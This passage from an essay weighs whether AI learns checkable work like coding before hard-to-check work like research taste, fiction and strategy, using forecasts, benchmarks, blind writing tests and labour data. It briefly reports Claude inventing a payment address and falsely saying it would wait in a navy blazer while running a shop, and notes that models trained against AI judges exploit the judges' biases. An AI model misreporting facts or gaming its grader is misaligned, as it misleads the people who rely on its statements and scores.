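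Their dates moved later and then earlier again. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AI that outperforms people across the board, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. The December 2025 version of their model predicted full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the earlier model had (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecasts slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

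The newest update, published on November 10, changed the forecasts more than any other that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. The forecasters calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November.

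These dates aren't perfectly comparable, because the group has changed its definitions. An automated coder is now AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly AI good enough that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

A grade for pace also doesn't test the predicted order. Seven of the 15 individual predictions that AI Futures Project graded were about computing power, and others were about revenue and company valuations. These scores might have been much the same if AI had developed good research taste before it could code. AI Futures Project did comment once on order, saying that AI was helping a good deal with coding but less with other parts of AI research. That agrees with the forecast, but it is a brief judgement by the forecasters themselves.

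### What other forecasters expect

Greenblatt gives about a 30% chance of what he calls "AI R&D parity" by the end of 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no humans involved by the same date at over 60%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating the current acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, but she attaches no probability to this conditional projection.

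The forecasts concern different milestones. Parity compares what AI and people contribute, so people could still be doing valuable research when it arrives. Clark's milestone takes people out of the process altogether, but a company could do that before the resulting research is as good as what people and AI produce together. His higher probability therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Greenblatt's. Superintelligence goes much further than any of the others. Greenblatt also made his forecast months before METR's assessment, which led several other forecasters to expect earlier dates.

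Neither these forecasts nor Wei's guess of 2027 gives separate dates for coding and research taste, so a forecaster could be right about the year but wrong about which skill took longest.

### Evidence from research itself

Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a project sounds like more than writing its code, but the total doesn't separate choosing a research question from managing a long piece of engineering. The estimate therefore shows that AI is taking over research quickly, but not which parts it is taking over first.

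In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

This fits poorly with a simple rule that AI automates coding first and ideas later, since thinking of a promising method is part of experiment selection. It fits Wei's law much better, because an agent got a score for each idea it tried and could drop the ones that failed. Taste is largely the ability to tell which ideas are promising before anyone has tested them, so an agent that can test ideas easily needs less of it.

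Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the best model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

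Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. This is stronger evidence of a lag than the original score, because these models had improved at many other tasks. But the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which succeed. A model with better judgement than the experts could also score badly. The human score of 77% suggests that the labels are noisy, which is one reason a task can be hard to verify.

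METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people who took the same tests. The models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and Greenblatt has observed that taste is improving, though more slowly. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it can't yet, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

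These results conflict with part of the November forecast. When Lifland and colleagues fit their model to METR's estimate of the acceleration, the model typically implies that AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is an inference from the speed of progress, and the direct tests suggest that AI had not reached that level.

Both could be right if taste depends on the kind of research. Someone trying to raise a model's score can often test an idea on a small model within days, while the value of a safety proposal may not be clear for years. Or AI may have sped up the engineering so much that Anthropic's progress doubled while people still chose most of the experiments. METR's assessment can't easily distinguish between these explanations because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If the second explanation is right, AI would still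 have to acquire most of its research taste, and the scenario that forecasts a superhuman researcher in 2027 allows only about five months for that after coding is fully automated.

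## Writing, strategy and jobs: whether work that is hard to check lags

A novelist or a head of corporate strategy rarely finds out quickly whether a choice was good, while AI researchers can test some of their ideas within days. Verifier's law implies that AI will take longest to learn work like the novelist's or the strategist's. But AI's prose proofs trailed its formal ones by only a year at the mathematical olympiad, and a gap that short in other fields would give people little time to move into work that is hard to check.

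### Why the lag might last

Suppose a company is choosing between two strategies that each take three years to play out. The better one succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. Nearly 100 companies would have to follow each strategy before the difference could be reliably distinguished from luck. A model learning to program can collect that many results in minutes. Books have a similar problem, because sales figures arrive after publication and depend on the cover and publicity as well as the prose.

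Without a usable check, a model has to imitate people or carry over skills from other training. Imitation is a particular problem for strategy because much of the published advice has never been tested, and a model that copies it learns to sound like a strategist whether or not the advice works. Toner gives business strategy and arranging summer camps for several children as examples of work with no good training signal.

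AI developers also have less to gain from fixing this. Epoch AI counts around 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the US with median pay of $133,000, against about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. On those figures, the wage bill for software is about nine times as large, so writing might lag even if it were as easy to grade.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects very fast progress in AI but allows that work that is hard to check may lag. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He thought AI would handle software projects from end to end in one or two years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or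 writing a novel.

These examples are hard to check for different reasons. Everyone would agree on whether a crew had reached Mars, and a laboratory can test whether a gene-editing method works. Those tasks are hard to check mainly because each attempt is slow and expensive. Better simulators might allow quicker, cheaper attempts, but they would not settle whether a novel is good.

### Why it might close

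Amodei is almost certain that AI will learn these tasks anyway. Patel objected that people become good at plenty of things without verifiable rewards, so the emphasis on checking suggests that models don't generalise well. Amodei replied that skills already carry over substantially from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't. He compared reinforcement learning with early language models: GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of texts and did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to a wider range of training tasks. This is an analogy from someone with a commercial interest in the outcome, though the olympiad's prose proofs may be an example of skills carrying over.

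Developers can also create a check where none exists, for example by writing a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a good answer should meet. A rubric for a business plan might require an estimate of the cost of winning a customer and an explanation of what happens if a rival cuts prices. Another AI model can then give graded scores to thousands of plans an hour, but the scores may not reflect quality. A plan can meet every requirement and still fail because nobody wants the product.

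*POLARIS* (2026) applies the idea to fiction. Its developers trained a small, nine-billion-parameter model to write long stories, using scores from Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the reward. The model ranked third of 14, behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The developers mostly used other AI judges for the final scores, to reduce the risk that the model had just learned one judge's preferences, but human readers might still disagree with all of the judges.

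AI judges agree with people often enough to be useful, but they make many mistakes. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares AI and expert work on professional tasks, the main AI judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). A model trained against an AI judge will learn to exploit any consistent bias the judge has, which, unlike random mistakes, doesn't average out over many attempts.

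AI judges are suspected of favouring the smooth, predictable prose that AI models produce. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this with open models at different stages of training, each of which judged 200 pairs of very short stories written by another family of models. Later training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely shifted their judgments towards predictable prose. This makes a feedback loop of ever blander writing less likely, although a model that judged writing poorly to begin with would still be a bad source of training feedback.

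A lag may also look larger than it is because people notice only finished successes. In 2026 a researcher in MATS, an AI safety training programme, asked 12 models spanning three years of progress to reproduce the same experiment. In the experiment, two players take turns choosing which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. A small image classifier then tries to identify the digit from the six visible pixels. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and gave each model three attempts.

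The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so a pass-or-fail test would have shown several years without progress and then sudden success. GPT-4o either left out the hardest part or got it wrong. The later o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as omitting a minus sign, which turned the two opponents into partners. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts substantially reproduced the experiment. The early attempts were so poor that there was little to grade, and the task could easily have looked unsuitable for training.

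Skill at strategy or writing could be growing unnoticed in the same way. But this task was code with a published original to copy, and it turned out to be quite easy to check. Nobody could list 14 requirements for a great novel and be as confident that a book meeting them all would be great.

### Blind tests of writing

Whether AI writes as well as professionals depends heavily on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and writers from leading US creative writing programmes for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Without knowing which excerpts were written by AI, 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated members of the public compared them in pairs, making 10,920 judgements.

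When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained writers chose the AI excerpt for quality only about a quarter of the time, as the study's odds ratios imply, while the general readers chose it about 57% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on individual authors' complete works. After that, the trained writers preferred the AI excerpt 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The median cost was $81 per author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which used 28 expert and 131 lay judges, also found that fine-tuning on high-quality books produced expert-level writing.

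This result is a problem for forecasts based on verifier's law. Fine-tuning on an author's books teaches a model to imitate them without checking its output, yet it was enough to outperform trained writers at a task that is hard to grade. The models dated from 2024, when AI systems still struggled with much longer programming tasks that software could check. However, the test favored imitation because it supplied the content and asked for a known author's style. It didn't test the separate skill of deciding what a new book should be about.

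The same experiment shows why readers are a difficult source of training rewards. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among the trained writers. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found a pattern behind such disagreements in 1,471 stories rated by 101 people. One group of readers, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and rich language, while another, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed. A developer could train a model to satisfy either group, but would have to choose whose ratings to use as the reward.

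Labels saying who wrote a story also affect its ratings. In a Villanova University study described by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, sometimes with a false label. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). But in *Bot or not*, an earlier version of the research, readers rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it.

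In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz that compared passages by famous authors with versions Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after seeing them. Readers preferred Claude to the astronomer Carl Sagan by 65% to 35% and the novelist Hilary Mantel to Claude by 56% to 44%. The other three contests were almost even. *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, which lists the results, argues that Claude's metaphors don't make sense when examined closely and that its sentences assert things without supporting one another. FlowingData (2026) points out that passages this short don't need sustained coherence. None of these blind tests used a whole book, so they can't show whether AI matches professionals at writing one, which Amodei was unsure about.

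Epoch AI's researcher also asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a longer piece, a newsletter article based on survey data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, he would still rather have rewritten it from scratch. He gave AI a 5% chance of succeeding at this task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. But Claude often had more trouble with the data analysis and graphs than with the prose, even though the analysis and graphs are easier to check. This is one person's judgment of a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

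### Strategy and other professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of office work, drawing on 44 occupations and on professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts in each field compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The best models were approaching professional quality in autumn 2025 and matched it within months.

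In early results, Claude Opus 4.1 won 45% of comparisons on spreadsheets and 48% on slides but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge work* (2025). Writing seems to lag, although tasks in different formats may also differ in other ways. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* suggests another explanation for the results by profession: models do best on self-contained projects when they have all the relevant background.

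GDPval provides little evidence about how well AI does strategy, because the experts judge the document and not what would happen if a company acted on it. A sales forecast can look professional and still be wrong. Testing the advice would mean giving AI plans to some businesses and human plans to similar ones, then following them for years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

Running a small business gives faster feedback. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude manage a small shop in its office, choosing stock, setting prices and serving staff. The mistakes Toner describes are hard to explain by verification alone. Claude didn't accept an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. It sent customers to a payment address it had made up, and told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer. It also sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

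These errors were quick to spot, and a shop's profit is an objective, graded score. Claude was failing at checkable parts of the job, possibly because it had to keep track of scattered information and bargain with people who enjoyed tricking it. A single shop run by an old model is too little evidence to judge how well AI manages businesses now, but it does show that poor results in business don't always mean the work is hard to check.

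### Why automating tasks may not eliminate jobs

Amodei described a series of milestones between AI writing code and software engineers losing work. AI might write 90% of the lines, then all of them, then do 90% of an engineer's tasks, including testing and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers could move to higher-level work. He also expects demand for engineers to fall by 90%, but later. When he spoke, AI was already writing at least 90% of the lines at Anthropic.

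A job can survive when AI takes over its hardest part, because another part then becomes the hard one. An Epoch AI researcher gives the example of preparing podcast questions. If AI writes better questions than the staff do, the hard part becomes understanding the answers well enough to ask a good follow-up during the recording. He thinks this can happen many times before a job disappears, so forecasts that treat a job as a single task will predict its automation too early.

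Employers can also move faster than verifier's law suggests, because they don't need to identify every mistake to profit from automation. Suppose a writer charges $20 for a product description and a model charges $1, but one in ten of the model's descriptions is bad enough to lose $50 in sales. The mistakes cost an average of $5 per description, so the employer still saves an average of $14 on each one without finding out which were bad. If each mistake cost $500, the same error rate would make the model $31 more expensive per description than the writer.

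Self-published fiction is a real market in which a bad purchase costs the reader only a few dollars. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 such books sold on Amazon. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of titles but only 12% of early sales, so they sold worse on average. These books' share of all sales still rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Among books with no AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The data can't prove that AI caused the fall, but they suggest that writers can lose income to AI that writes less popular books, if it produces enough of them.

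A newspaper editor has more to lose from a bad piece. beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) reports Semafor's analysis of 310 guest columns published over a month in three leading US newspapers. The AI detector Pangram labelled only ten as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. The true figure could be higher, because the same detector caught just 3% of the excerpts from fine-tuned models in the 2025 writing experiment.

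### What the labour data show so far

Karpathy's scores for 342 US occupations, which he posted in March 2026, measured exposure to AI, so they do not directly test his argument about verifiability. Ma (2026), in *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis...*, reports that programmers, writers, editors and graphic designers all scored 9 out of 10, while roofers and janitors scored 1. A measure of verifiability would have separated programmers from writers. It might also have given roofing a high score, just as plumbing repairs score highly on Wei's criteria. Karpathy soon withdrew the scores, which he described as a two-hour project that people had "wildly misinterpreted".

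Actual job losses don't neatly follow the predicted order. Goldman Sachs sees AI hurting jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech, as Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Clients judge graphic design and much of marketing largely by taste. Some of the marketing losses do fit the law, since Founder Collective expected performance marketing to be automated early because companies can count clicks and sales. Graphic design is better explained by how little harm errors do, since a client loses almost nothing by rejecting a poor design and asking for another.

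In programming, the forecast about checkable work and the forecast about jobs should agree. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers would be in turmoil, with AI able to do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who could manage teams of AIs would earn a great deal. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found early signs of such a split in US payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations was stable or growing. In early 2026, job postings for software engineers of all levels were up 11% on the year before, according to Citadel Securities figures cited by Ma.

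Young developers' employment began falling when the best models could do only short programming tasks, so AI may not fully explain the fall. Sceptics think companies have used AI as an excuse to reverse their overhiring during the pandemic. *AI 2027* may have been right about junior engineers partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs, so Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 would not capture it. The report names AI only as a possible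 cause, and a total for all white-collar work can't show whether the checkable jobs went first.
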